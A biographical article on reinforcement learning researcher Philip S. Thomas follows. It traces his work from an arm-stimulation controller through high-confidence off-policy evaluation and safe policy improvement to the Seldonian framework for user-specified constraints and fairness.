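# Philip S. Thomas: a professional biography of the safe reinforcement learning researcher

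## Studies at Case Western Reserve and first research at UMass Amherst, to 2014

Philip S. Thomas is an American computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. He is best known for algorithms that let users specify unwanted behavior and keep its probability below a limit they set. According to *Philip S. Thomas*, his page at the University of Massachusetts (UMass) Amherst, he earned a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2008 and a master's in 2009 at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, both under Michael Branicky, and a doctorate at UMass in 2015 under Andrew Barto, with a dissertation on safe reinforcement learning. He was then a postdoctoral researcher with Emma Brunskill at Carnegie Mellon University. *Philip Thomas*, a UMass Amherst staff profile,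 dates that post to 2015–2017 and his return to UMass as an assistant professor to fall 2017. He is now an associate professor there and co-directs the laboratory where he was once a student.

His first research project had a medical purpose, and it contained no guarantees of the kind that later made his name.

### A controller for a paralyzed arm

A spinal cord injury can leave a person unable to move an arm whose muscles and nerves are mostly intact. Functional electrical stimulation (FES) moves such an arm by sending current through electrodes under the skin to the nerves that drive each muscle. It is hard to choose how much current each muscle should get from moment to moment. In 2007 Kathleen Jagodnik and Antonie van den Bogert tested a proportional-derivative (PD) controller on a paralyzed subject. It set the stimulation levels by multiplying the error in each joint angle, and the speed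 of each joint, by fixed numbers. They often had to retune those numbers between days, and even within a session, because the arm's behavior kept changing. The subject's biceps also contracted on its own.

In his 2009 master's thesis, *A Reinforcement Learning Controller for Functional Electrical Stimulation of a Human Arm*, Thomas set out to build a controller that would retune itself. He credits van den Bogert with the idea of using RL. Other researchers had already trained an RL controller to move an arm, but it needed 2,000 to 5,000 practice movements. That was too many for a patient, so Thomas aimed for 200 to 300.

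He worked with a simulated arm that moves without friction in a horizontal plane and has two joints, the shoulder and the elbow. Six muscles drive it, two of which act across both joints. Each practice movement lasts two seconds. Every 0.02 seconds the controller reads six numbers that describe the arm's state (two joint angles, two joint speeds and two target angles) and chooses six stimulation levels between 0 and 100 percent. The rule it uses to choose them is its policy. The record of one run of the policy, here one reaching movement, is a trajectory, and the total reward from that run is the return.

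The reward at each instant was

r = −d − 0.016 × (u₁² + … + u₆²),

where d is the distance of the hand from its target, with each arm segment counted as one unit long, and u₁ to u₆ are the six stimulation levels. The controller therefore loses reward for being far from the target and, to a lesser degree, for effort. Nobody tells it which stimulation would have been correct. That is what separates RL from supervised learning, where the training data contain the right answers. In RL problems "we just know how good the outcome is," as Thomas put it many years later in UMass Amherst's *Pioneering AI Research to Address Complex Challenges in Society* (2025).

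The learning method was an actor-critic, which trains two functions side by side. The actor holds the policy, and the critic estimates the value V(s) of a state s, which is the reward still to come from that state, with later rewards counting for less.

1. The actor turns the current state into six outputs. The controller adds random noise to them, so that the arm does something slightly different from what the policy prescribes, and squeezes the results into the permitted range.
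2. The arm moves for 0.02 seconds, ends up in a new state s′, and the controller computes the reward r.
3. The controller compares what happened with what the critic had predicted: δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. Researchers call δ the temporal-difference (TD) error. If it is positive, things went better than expected.
4. The actor's weights change in proportion to δ times the noise. After a pleasant surprise the policy shifts toward the noise it has just tried, and after a disappointment it shifts the other way.
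5. The critic's weights change in proportion to δ as well, which brings its next prediction closer to the truth.

The thesis uses a version of these equations for continuous time, which Doya published in 2000, but the logic is the same.

The system failed when it started from random weights, usually because it learned a policy that brought only one joint to its target angle. Thomas therefore first trained the actor to imitate the PD controller, using 550,000 examples, and then continued training it with RL. He scored every controller by its average return over a fixed set of 256 movements. All scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. On the unaltered arm, the PD controller scored −0.18 and the imitation −0.21, and no controller he tried did better than −0.17.

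He then tested the controllers on altered versions of the arm. One test added a constant 20 percent stimulation to the biceps to mimic the human subject's spasms. The PD controller's score fell to −0.41 and the imitation's to −0.65. Another test cut the response of the long head of the triceps to a fifth of the commanded level, which made the arm overshoot its target. With settings that favored fast learning, the actor-critic corrected for the biceps within a few hundred movements and removed the triceps overshoot within 200. With the same settings on the unaltered arm, however, the hand began to oscillate around the target within the first 1,000 movements, and performance later collapsed. With slower settings, the actor-critic stayed stable for millions of movements but learned too slowly to be useful to a patient.

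Thomas found two solutions. The simpler one, which Thomas, Branicky and colleagues described in *Application of the Actor-Critic Architecture to Functional Electrical Stimulation Control* (2009), is to use the fast settings for the first couple of hundred movements, then switch to the slow ones, and switch back whenever the arm changes. The other, which appears in the thesis, replaces the critic's neural network with a grid of 4,096 stored points, so that a correction in one region of the state space leaves distant regions unchanged. With this critic, about 11 of 16 runs on the biceps test still scored around −0.2 after 50,000 movements, and the rest ended no worse than −0.35. The case for learning is strongest on this test, where the PD controller scored only −0.41. On the triceps test, the two controllers scored almost the same (the PD controller already had −0.19), and the gain from learning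 was mainly a smaller overshoot.

Thomas reported two results in his thesis that remained unexplained. First, even the improved controllers could become unstable after roughly 10,000 movements. This is of little practical concern in a clinic, but it means that their stability had been observed but not proved. Second, with the fast settings, which left the critic frozen, the arm still adapted to the biceps spasm when he replaced δ with random negative numbers. The quick adaptation is therefore poor evidence that the actor was learning from the critic's predictions in the way the five steps above suggest.

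Jagodnik continued the project, with Thomas as second author, and next studied whether a user could train the controller by rating how good its movements looked. In *Human-Like Rewards to Train a Reinforcement Learning Controller for Planar Arm Movement* (2016), Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues used a small program in place of human users to give each finished movement a mark from −2 to +2. The simulated arm now had three muscles at half strength, and a movement counted as a success if the hand was inside a target zone for at least the final tenth of a second. After about 4,000 practice movements, controllers trained with both the marks and the automatic reward succeeded 94.0 percent of the time, compared with 69.6 percent for those trained with the automatic reward alone.

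A year later, Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues (2017) used ratings from real people in *Training an Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Controller for Arm Movement Using Human-Generated Rewards*. Ten volunteers without neurological impairments watched animations of the arm and rated them, in five sessions of 500 movements each. On 500 new movements, the resulting controllers succeeded 98.26 percent of the time and the PD controller 43.0 percent, partly because the PD controller was tuned for an arm at full strength. Controllers trained on the imitation ratings did slightly better, at 99.20 percent, which is not surprising because the program gave its highest ratings for nearly the same thing the test counted as success. Of more interest to future users, volunteers whose ratings were inconsistent trained controllers just as good as those trained by consistent volunteers, though ten people are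 too few to settle the matter. Both studies used a simulated arm.

### Andrew Barto's laboratory and coagent networks

In 1990, Vijaykumar Gullapalli published the rule that Doya later adopted for moving the actor toward noise that gave better-than-expected results. Gullapalli was a doctoral student of Andrew Barto at UMass Amherst, where Thomas went next.

Barto arrived there in 1977 as a postdoctoral researcher, according to UMass Amherst's *Andrew G. Barto*, and later co-founded the Autonomous Learning Laboratory. He wanted to explore a theory that individual nerve cells seek pleasure and avoid pain. With Richard Sutton, who soon joined him as a doctoral student, he turned this into a theory of machine learning, when the subject was, in his words, "extremely unfashionable." The two wrote the standard textbook on RL and received the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for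 laying the foundations of the field. Barto co-directed the laboratory until he retired in 2012, while Thomas was still his student. The laboratory lists Thomas among Barto's last graduates, in 2015, next to Bruno Castro da Silva, with whom he now runs it.

Thomas's first large project at UMass was on coagent networks, which are neural networks in which every unit, or every small group of units, is its own RL agent. The design takes the idea of the hedonistic neuron almost literally. He developed it in two 2011 papers, *Conjugate Markov Decision Processes*, written with Barto, and another he wrote alone.

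Engineers ordinarily train a neural network by backpropagation. They compute the error at the output and pass it backwards, layer by layer, so that each unit receives a correction based on the weights of all the units that come after it. The arm controller also relied on this method. Noise entered only at the six outputs, and backpropagation then assigned credit or blame to each weight inside the network. It is hard to see how a brain could do the same, because a nerve cell would need precise information about the strength of connections far downstream, and that information would have to travel against the direction in which the cell sends signals.

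In *Policy Gradient Coagent Networks* (2011), Thomas gave each module an update rule that uses only the module's own input and output and the TD error, a single number that the critic broadcasts to every module. He offered the rule partly to make RL methods more biologically plausible.

In its simplest form the rule looks like this. Let x be the input to a unit, u the output it draws at random, w its weights, and π(u | x) the probability, fixed by the weights, of drawing u given x. After each step the weights change by

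α × δ × ∂ ln π(u | x) / ∂w,

where α is a small step size and δ is the TD error. If δ is positive, the unit becomes more likely to give the same output to the same input, and if δ is negative, less likely. No other unit's weights appear in the formula.

Units that each follow a local rule can improve the network as a whole because of how their probabilities combine. In a network without loops, the probability of a particular pattern of outputs is the product of the probabilities of each unit's output given its own input. The logarithm of that product is a sum, and only one term contains the weights of any given unit. The direction in which those weights should move to raise the expected return (the policy gradient) therefore depends on that term and on how well things went. When all units follow the local rule at once, the network follows the same gradient as it would under central direction.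 The updates are noisy, however, because every unit receives the same δ whether or not its own output made any difference, and the irrelevant part takes many trials to average out.

Thomas kept working on the idea after he became a professor. In *Asynchronous Coagent Networks*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2020, Kostas, Nota and Thomas (2019) proved that algorithms of this family converge to locally optimal policies, meaning policies that no small change would improve. They also extended the theory to networks with loops and to networks whose units do not all compute at the same time. The second extension matters outside biology because in hierarchical RL one part of a system chooses a skill, such as walking to the door, and another part carries it out over many steps, so the parts run at different rates. Researchers had derived special learning rules for such designs, including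 the option-critic. Kostas and colleagues could treat these designs as coagent networks, which made the special derivations unnecessary.

Kostas, Jordan and colleagues made the practical case for the coagent rule in *Coagent Networks* (2023). Backpropagation relies on the derivative of a unit's output with respect to its weights, which measures how a small change in the weights would alter the output. When the output is a random draw, this derivative generally does not exist. The reparameterization trick gets around this only in special cases. The coagent rule avoids the problem because it uses the probability of the draw and does not differentiate through the draw itself. This makes the rule useful for networks with random units, even to an engineer who does not care how brains learn. For ordinary networks, backpropagation is still available, and it calculates each unit's contribution directly,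 so the contribution does not have to be found by trial.

### Other early collaborations

In these years Thomas also worked a good deal with fellow students on basic RL methods. With George Konidaris and Sarah Osentoski, he published a way to represent the value function as a weighted sum of cosine waves over the state variables (2011), so that designers need not invent features for each new problem. With Konidaris and Scott Niekum, he published TDγ (2011), which combines predictions that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on into a single estimate of the return. The usual method, TD(λ), weights these predictions by a parameter that someone has to set by hand, whereas TDγ derives the weights from a model of how uncertainty grows with the length of the look-ahead. The three listed themselves alphabetically and added a footnote: "All three authors are primary authors on this occasion."

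In *Natural Temporal Difference Learning* (2014), William Dabney and Thomas then applied the natural gradient to learning value functions. An ordinary gradient step depends on how the function is parameterized, and the natural gradient corrects for that.

Of Thomas's papers from this period, *Projected Natural Actor-Critic* (2013) points most clearly to his later work. He wrote it with Dabney, Stephen Giguere and Sridhar Mahadevan, another director of the laboratory. The method requires the designer to specify, before learning starts, a region of policies known to be safe. If a learning step would take the policy outside that region, the algorithm moves the policy back in. In one case study, which again uses the simulated arm, the safe region limits the controller's gains, the numbers by which it multiplies the errors, to restrict the forces on the upper arm. Unlike the controller in the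 master's thesis, this one cannot make a thousand good movements and then leave the safe region.

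## The PhD on safe reinforcement learning and the work with Adobe Research

The 2013 projection method works only if the designer already knows which policies are safe, which requires at least a rough model of the system. Hospitals and companies have no such model of their patients or customers, but they do have records of the decisions they made under their current policy and the outcomes. In his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) set out to show that such records can be enough to trust a new policy that nobody has ever run.

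Barto chaired the dissertation committee, with Sridhar Mahadevan, Shlomo Zilberstein and Weibo Gong as the other members. Thomas did the work between March 2014 and August 2015, much of it with Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh of Adobe Research. Adobe sells a product that decides which advertisement each visitor to a website sees, so it had both the problem Thomas was studying and the data. The three published two papers together in 2015. The first, on evaluating policies, lists Thomas under both Adobe Research and UMass.

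Thomas did not expect much at the start. His first experiments used a toy problem with two states and two actions, and even there he needed millions of trajectories to get a decent guarantee.

### Judging a policy by another policy's data

Researchers call this task off-policy evaluation: estimating how well a new policy would do from data collected while a different policy was running. Thomas used importance sampling, which reweights each old trajectory by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take the recorded actions. The weight is a product with one factor for each decision:

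w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | s_T) / π_old(a_T | s_T)],

where π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in situation s, and T is the number of decisions.

In a trajectory with two decisions, the old policy might have a probability of 0.3 of taking the first recorded action and the new policy 0.6, while both have 0.5 for the second. The weight is then (0.6/0.3) × (0.5/0.5) = 2. A return of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, counts as 0.8, because the new policy would produce this trajectory twice as often. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return. Computing it doesn't require knowing how patients or customers respond to a decision, because the probabilities of their responses are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio.

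If the new policy takes actions that the old one never took, the data contain nothing about the results of those actions. The estimate then tends to be too low, which is harmless when only a lower bound is needed.

The main problem is the multiplication. Thomas illustrates it with a gridworld, a board of 4 × 4 squares on which a program moves toward a goal in at most 100 steps. The old policy chose among four directions at random, so a single factor could be almost 4, and the largest possible weight was close to 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. In 500,000 simulated runs, about 70 percent of the weighted returns were practically zero and the largest was 68, although no actual return can exceed 1. Their average, 0.900, matched the true value to three decimals. With only a few runs, however, the estimate would usually be far too low and occasionally extremely high. Such a distribution has a heavy upper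 tail.

### From an estimate to a guarantee

A business or a patient's health should not depend on an estimate of this kind. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) therefore computed a high-confidence lower bound, which the true expected return meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the procedure gives a bound that is too high at most one time in twenty.

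Many formulas, called concentration inequalities, give such bounds. Most take the average of the sample and subtract a margin that grows with the largest value the data could contain, so the bound is too low to be useful when that value is extremely large. Thomas and his co-authors compared four of these inequalities on the mountain car problem, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to back up one slope to gain the speed to climb the other. Their 100,000 trajectories had an average weighted return of 0.191. The largest weighted return they observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion.

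| Inequality | What drives the margin | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff–Hoeffding | Largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Maurer and Pontil | Largest possible value, divided by n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest value observed | 0.055 |
| The new inequality | A chosen cap | 0.154 |

Here n is the number of trajectories. Since no return is below 0, the first two bounds are worthless.

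The new inequality replaces every weighted return X above a cap c with c itself. Write Y for the capped values, Ȳ for their average and V for their sample variance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true expected return is at least

Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Capping can only lower an average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The cap, c, replaces the enormous maximum in the formula. It has to be high enough to preserve most of the return without inflating the last term. In the mountain car example, the best value of c was around 100. The proof requires that c not depend on the data in the formula, so Thomas chose it using a separate portion of the trajectories, a twentieth of them in the paper and a fifth in the dissertation.

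Léon Bottou and colleagues had published a similar idea in 2013, but Thomas did not discover it until mid-2015. They set the largest weights to zero and chose the threshold from the same data they used to compute the bound, so their guarantee is approximate. In the dissertation's experiments, Thomas got tighter bounds than theirs, even when he used the same simple form of importance sampling.

The capped bound is cautious because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. In Thomas's tests its error rate was close to zero, although 5 percent was allowed. He therefore also offered two approximate methods. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution. This becomes reasonable with enough data, but a heavy upper tail can greatly increase the amount needed, and until then the test is usually too cautious. The bootstrap draws 2,000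 new samples from the recorded data, with replacement, and measures how much their averages vary. It assumes that the recorded data resemble the distribution they came from. It gave the tightest bounds, with an error rate near 5 percent and sometimes above it. Thomas defends its use by pointing out that medical researchers rely on the same method.

That defense does not cover every case. The dissertation's preferred version combines the bootstrap with a weighted estimator, which varies less because it divides by the sum of the importance weights. With very few trajectories, this estimator mostly reflects the old policy's performance, so the bounds were often too high when the new policy was worse. Thomas points out that they were still reasonable bounds on the old policy's performance, so they rarely led to falsely concluding that the new policy was better. This is a fair answer for a company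 deciding whether to switch, but the capped bound is better suited to anyone who needs to know the new policy's actual performance.

### The advertising case

The dissertation's main practical example uses a simulator of visitors to a Fortune 20 company's website, which Adobe built from the site's data. Ten numbers describe each visitor. At every visit, the policy chooses between two groups of advertisements, and a click earns a reward of 1. A trajectory covers ten visits by one person. Advertising systems commonly maximize the chance of a click on the current visit, whereas an RL policy can also account for later visits.

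Thomas evaluated the new policy with 100,000 trajectories. The existing policy had produced 90 percent of them, and a policy that picked between the two groups at random had produced the rest, as is common in the industry.

- The observed click rate of the existing policy was 0.00432, or 4.32 clicks per thousand visits.
- The 95 percent lower bound for the new policy was 0.00447.
- The best single estimate for the new policy was 0.00484.
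- The "true" rate of the new policy, which Thomas measured by running it on two million simulated trajectories, was 0.004957.

The bound is above the existing click rate, so the data support switching to the new policy. That policy raised the click rate by about 15 percent, but the bound guaranteed an increase of only 3.5 percent because clicks are rare and behavior is almost random.

The first paper had needed far more data for a similar result. In that simulator, built from another company's website, it took two million trajectories of 20 visits each to show with 95 percent confidence that the new policy was better at all. The lower bound was then 0.077 clicks per trajectory, against 0.0765 for the existing policy, and Thomas and colleagues conceded that so small a guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. With five million trajectories, the bound rose to 0.0803. Part of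 the later progress came from a better estimator, which weights each reward only by the decisions that preceded it. But the dissertation's trajectories were also half as long, which makes the weights much less extreme, so the drop from two million trajectories to 100,000 can't be credited to the method alone.

Thomas plotted the bound for every confidence level in a single chart, which he called a risk quantification plot. It shows a manager how confident they can be, given the data, that the new policy reaches any given click rate. When he finished the dissertation, researchers at Adobe were using these plots to evaluate new policies and were working to hand the technology to the product team.

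### Searching for a better policy

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), presented at ICML, describes an algorithm that finds a new policy itself instead of relying on someone else to supply one. The user sets a baseline, usually the performance of the existing policy, and a probability δ. The algorithm's chance of returning a policy that performs below the baseline must be at most δ.

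The obvious approach, computing the lower bound for every policy and returning the one with the highest, fails because each additional policy tested adds another chance of error. Suppose two policies are both worse than the baseline, and the test wrongly passes each with probability 5 percent. An algorithm that returns whichever policy passes can then make a mistake with probability as high as 10 percent. A real search covers a great many policies and favors those whose performance the data happen to overestimate. In preliminary experiments, Thomas found that this approach made far too many errors.

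His solution is to split the data.

1. The algorithm sets aside one fifth of the trajectories for the search and keeps the other four fifths for the test.
2. On the search data it looks for a single candidate policy. It predicts which policies would pass the later test and picks the one with the highest estimated return among them.
3. It computes the lower bound for this candidate on the test data, which have played no part in the search.
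4. If the bound reaches the baseline, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found (NSF), and the old policy stays in place.

This check on held-back data is the safety test. Because the algorithm tests only one policy, the error rate stays at δ regardless of how the search found that policy. A poor search only makes the algorithm return NSF more often.

With little data, the search tends to pick policies that look very good on the one fifth of the trajectories it uses but then fail the test. Thomas and his coauthors countered this by keeping the candidate close to the existing policy. For example, if the candidate may move only halfway, an action that the existing policy takes with probability 0.4 must keep a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm chooses how far the candidate may move by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on most of the search data and checking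 the result on the rest.

The mountain car experiments used δ = 0.05 and averaged results over 100 trials. With 50 trajectories, the capped bound never changed the policy. It produced improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when the search was restricted. With 5,000 trajectories, the capped bound, the t-test and the bootstrap all led to an optimal policy.

Thomas and his coauthors also ran the procedure repeatedly, using each new policy to collect data for the next. They called this version Daedalus, after the craftsman of Greek myth who urged his son Icarus to be careful. It learned faster than a single large step because better policies generate trajectories that provide more information about even better policies. With the bootstrap, it found improvements from as few as 50 trajectories.

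The guarantee holds for each round, so over k rounds the chance of at least one bad policy can reach kδ. (The conference paper gives 2δ for any number of rounds, but the dissertation gives kδ.) Most of the experiments used a variant called Daedalus2, which reuses its old test data. Those data have already influenced which policy ran next, and therefore which data the next search used, so the proof covers this variant only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues argued that the effect is small and that reuse provides much more data.

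The error counts support the safety claims, though unevenly. On the mountain car problem, a policy was wrongly declared safe in fewer than 0.6 percent of decisions, and on a gridworld there were no such errors in 100 trials. The advertising simulator also produced no errors, but it was run for only ten trials. An algorithm with a 5 percent error rate would make no mistakes in ten trials about 60 percent of the time.

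### How far the guarantee reaches

Older methods also offered guarantees, but they needed too much data to be practical. By Thomas's account, one algorithm with a proof that it comes close to the optimal policy needed about 10¹⁷ time steps on a gridworld similar to his, whereas his own needed about 1,000 to make an improvement. However, the older algorithm is guaranteed, with high probability, to end up near the best policy, while Thomas's may leave the policy unchanged. For this reason, he dropped the name "high confidence policy improvement" in the dissertation and called the method safe policy improvement.

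Thomas explains that the 95 percent guarantee applies to the whole procedure before it is run, so a policy the algorithm returns is not necessarily good with 95 percent confidence. An algorithm that returns NSF 95 percent of the time and a terrible policy the other 5 percent satisfies the definition, yet every policy it returns is bad. A user who asks for an impossibly high baseline should therefore be suspicious if the algorithm returns a policy.

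The methods also still need a lot of data. Importance weights become unmanageable when trajectories are long or the new policy differs greatly from the old one, and Thomas says the methods cannot yet handle either case. Hospitals, which have the strongest reason to want a guarantee, often have far fewer patients than a large website has visitors.

The most serious weakness is that the proofs assume stationarity, meaning that the process that produces situations and rewards stays the same from one trajectory to the next. More data does not remove this assumption. Thomas gives the example of bacteria that become resistant to a drug after a hospital has collected its records. The old data then make the drug look better than it now is, and the bound can be too high more often than δ allows. The advertising results do not test this assumption, because they come from a simulator that does not change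 over time.

Thomas returned to the problem twice with Theocharous. In *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (2017), written with Ghavamzadeh, Emma Brunskill and others, he treated the estimates from successive periods as a time series and forecast the next value, whereas ordinary methods average over the past. This greatly reduced the error of the estimates on digital marketing data but did not yet provide a guarantee. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), whose first author was Yash Chandak, a doctoral student at UMass, added the safety test. Its algorithm forecasts how a candidate policy will perform, puts a confidence interval around the forecast, and keeps the existing policy if the interval's lower bound is too low. The method assumes that performance changes smoothly, so it can follow a gradual drift in customers'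 tastes but not a sudden change. Its intervals are approximate because they come from a form of the bootstrap.

Even if the environment never changes, the guarantee covers only the return, which is calculated from rewards that someone has to define. If they reward the wrong thing, a policy can pass the safety test and still behave in ways its owner would not accept. Thomas raised this problem in the dissertation but did not solve it, and it led him to the user-defined constraints of his next project.

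## The postdoctoral years with Emma Brunskill and the Seldonian framework, 2015 to 2019

The methods in Thomas's dissertation needed more data than most hospitals have, and they could limit only one kind of failure, a drop in return. Thomas worked on both problems with Emma Brunskill during his postdoctoral years at Carnegie Mellon, and they kept publishing together after Brunskill moved to Stanford and Thomas returned to Amherst.

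### Better estimates from less data

The main example of their work on scarce data is an estimator called MAGIC, which Thomas and Brunskill (2016) presented in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. They judged estimators by their mean squared error, which is the variance of an estimate plus the square of its bias. Plain importance sampling has no bias but a very large variance. The main alternative is to use the data to build a model of the environment that predicts the likely results of each action, and then calculate how well the new policy would do in that model. This estimate varies less because it uses no importance weights. But if the model leaves out something important, the estimate settles on a wrong value, and more data won't correct it.

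Approximate bounds such as the bootstrap do not require an unbiased estimate, so Thomas and Brunskill were willing to accept a little bias if it removed a lot of variance.

They started from the doubly robust estimator, which Jiang and Li had brought to RL in 2015. It takes the model's prediction and corrects it with what happened in the recorded trajectories. The correction for each decision is

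w × [R + γ v̂(s′) − q̂(s, a)],

where w is the importance weight, R the reward received, q̂(s, a) the return the model predicts after action a in situation s, and v̂(s′) the return it predicts from the next situation. The bracket has the same form as the TD error in the arm controller. Thomas and Brunskill divided each weight by the sum of the weights at that step and called the result the weighted doubly robust (WDR) estimator.

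In Thomas and Brunskill's simulations, WDR had the lowest error of all the estimators based on importance sampling, and on one gridworld test its error was less than a tenth of the next lowest. It did not always beat the plain model, and they built two small problems to show why. In ModelFail, the model cannot represent the environment, so the model's error stops falling while WDR's continues toward zero. In ModelWin, the model soon becomes correct, but outcomes are random, so the bracketed terms are rarely exactly zero. The importance weights magnify these chance differences, making WDR less accurate than the model it started from.

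MAGIC combines the two. It computes several estimates, each of which uses WDR for the rewards up to some step j and the model for everything after it. A small j gives low variance but more bias, and a large j the reverse. MAGIC then averages these estimates with weights x, chosen to minimize the estimated mean squared error,

xᵀ(Ω + bbᵀ)x,

where Ω contains the estimated variances and covariances and b the estimated biases. The biases are the difficult part, since they depend on the true value that the whole exercise is meant to find. Thomas and Brunskill measured how far each estimate lies outside a confidence interval around WDR's. With little data the interval is wide, so the method assumes little bias and can lean on the model. As the interval narrows, a bad model falls outside it and loses weight.

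On most of the test problems, MAGIC roughly matched or beat the better of its two ingredients, though it did slightly worse than the model on ModelWin. It beat both on a problem where the model lacks information only at the start of each trajectory, as when a tutoring program doesn't yet know what a student knows. These were small simulations, and some were designed to bring out this contrast. MAGIC gives an estimate without a guarantee, so it is better suited to choosing a promising policy than to proving that one is safe. Thomas also lists a 2017 paper with Guo and Brunskill on evaluation over long trajectories, a case the dissertation had left open.

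### The Seldonian project

*Science* received the first version of a paper on the other problem, the narrow definition of failure, in November 2016. Thomas, Bruno Castro da Silva (then at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil), Barto and Brunskill released a preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, in August 2017. The journal accepted the paper in October 2019, nearly three years after the first submission, and published it that November as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The published version added two authors, Stephen Giguere and Yuriy Brun of UMass, who worked mainly on classification experiments that were not in the preprint. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Thomas conceived the idea with early guidance from Barto, and Thomas and Brunskill worked out the mathematical formulation.

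The authors call their algorithms Seldonian after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series, according to the laboratory's explanation on UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page. They explain the choice in the preprint by noting that Seldon lives in a universe where the Three Laws of Robotics, which make no allowance for probability, have failed to control robots, and that he solves a prediction problem that would probably have needed probabilistic constraints. The Three Laws come from Asimov's robot stories, although a 2019 Stanford News release reads as though Seldon had proclaimed them. A Seldonian algorithm offers a weaker guarantee than the laws do.

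### Designers and users

The UMass Amherst laboratory argues that the people who design learning algorithms should give users a way to rule out behavior they don't want. Users may be doctors or managers who know their own field well but have no training in statistics. When a learning system treats people badly, the laboratory thinks "what did the user do wrong when applying our ML algorithms?" is the wrong question, because misbehaving systems are too common to blame on a few irresponsible users.

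The preprint supports this with an invented hiring problem, in which a company predicts applicants' aptitude from a score for résumé quality. The applicants come from two equally large groups with average aptitudes of 1 and −1, and each résumé score equals the applicant's aptitude plus random noise. The most accurate prediction, measured by squared error, is two thirds of the résumé score. On average, this prediction underrates the stronger group by about a third of a point (0.67 instead of 1) and overrates the weaker group by the same amount (−0.67 instead of −1).

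The gap comes from the goal of minimizing squared error, which pulls predictions toward the middle when the information is noisy. The usual explanations don't apply, because the data are unbiased, the groups are the same size, and the algorithm never sees which group an applicant belongs to. The straight line is already the most accurate prediction possible, so neither more data nor a more flexible curve would help. A separate line for each group would remove the gap in this case, but the company would need to know every new applicant's group, which résumés usually don't state.

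The company could also subtract λ times a penalty for the gap from the algorithm's objective. Thomas and colleagues found that λ had to be about 4.9 to bring the average gap down to 0.1. Half that value leaves the gap well above the limit, and double makes the predictions less accurate than necessary. They could find the right value only because they had invented the applicants and could generate as many as they liked. A real user could much more easily state the limit of 0.1, which is in the same units as the predictions.

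This is a good argument for giving the statistical work to the designer. It is less useful for deciding who is responsible for the outcome, because the user still decides what counts as unacceptable and how much risk to take.

### How the guarantee works

The user supplies a function g that measures undesirable behavior. For a solution θ, which may be a policy or a prediction rule, g(θ) is above zero if the behavior is undesirable and at or below zero if it is acceptable. In the hiring example, g(θ) is the size of the gap minus 0.1. The user also chooses the largest acceptable probability of failure, δ. The designer has to build an algorithm, alg, that satisfies

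Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data the algorithm receives.

As in the dissertation, the probability describes the whole procedure, not any single solution it returns. Also, g is usually an average over many people or days, so a solution that satisfies the limit can still harm an individual. If the user sets several limits, each has its own δ. With three limits at 5 percent, the chance of breaking at least one can be as high as 15 percent, unless the user combines them into a single condition.

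Users only need to provide a way to estimate g from data and do not need to know its value for any solution. The algorithm then uses the data split and safety test from the dissertation. The dissertation's algorithms are a special case in which g measures the drop in return.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that every record in the test data gives one estimate of g. For the candidate, these estimates have an average of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The average is on the acceptable side of zero, but that could be luck. Student's t-test gives the upper bound

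average + t × (standard deviation / √m),

where m is the number of records and t is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05.

- With 1,000 records, the bound is about −0.010. It is below zero, so the algorithm returns the candidate.
- With 100 records, the bound is about +0.013. The algorithm returns NSF, although the candidate looks just as good.

With the t-test, the candidate passes at roughly 270 records. Because the t-test is only approximate, the authors call algorithms that depend on it or on similar methods quasi-Seldonian. A strictly Seldonian algorithm can use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of possible values. If each estimate can lie between −1 and 1, the same candidate would need about 15,000 records to pass with this inequality. Most of the practical results therefore rely on the approximate methods.

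Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not suit applications that have no existing method to fall back on when the algorithm returns NSF. An algorithm that always returned NSF would satisfy the formula, so only experiments can show whether a Seldonian algorithm is useful.

### Grades and insulin

The first experiment used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict their average grade in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. Thomas and colleagues tried three standard methods, which were linear regression, a neural network and a random forest. On average, all three predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the average errors for the two groups differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. An admissions office that used these predictions would put women at a disadvantage.

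The authors then set a limit of 0.05 points on the difference, with δ = 0.05. Two quasi-Seldonian versions of their algorithm stayed within the limit and never returned NSF. Because the limit applies only to errors, the average prediction for women can differ from that for men if their actual grades differ.

Someone else might define fairness in another way, so Giguere and Brun's experiments let the user type in a definition. The expression |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, for instance, means that the false negative rates for men and women may differ by at most 0.1. The algorithm had to predict whether a student's average would be above 3.0, under five definitions from the research literature:

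| Definition | What should be similar for men and women |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of students with a positive prediction |
| Disparate impact | The same share, compared as a ratio |
| Equal opportunity | The share of positive predictions among students who do get above 3.0 |
| Predictive equality | The share of positive predictions among students who don't |
| Equalized odds | Both of the last two shares |

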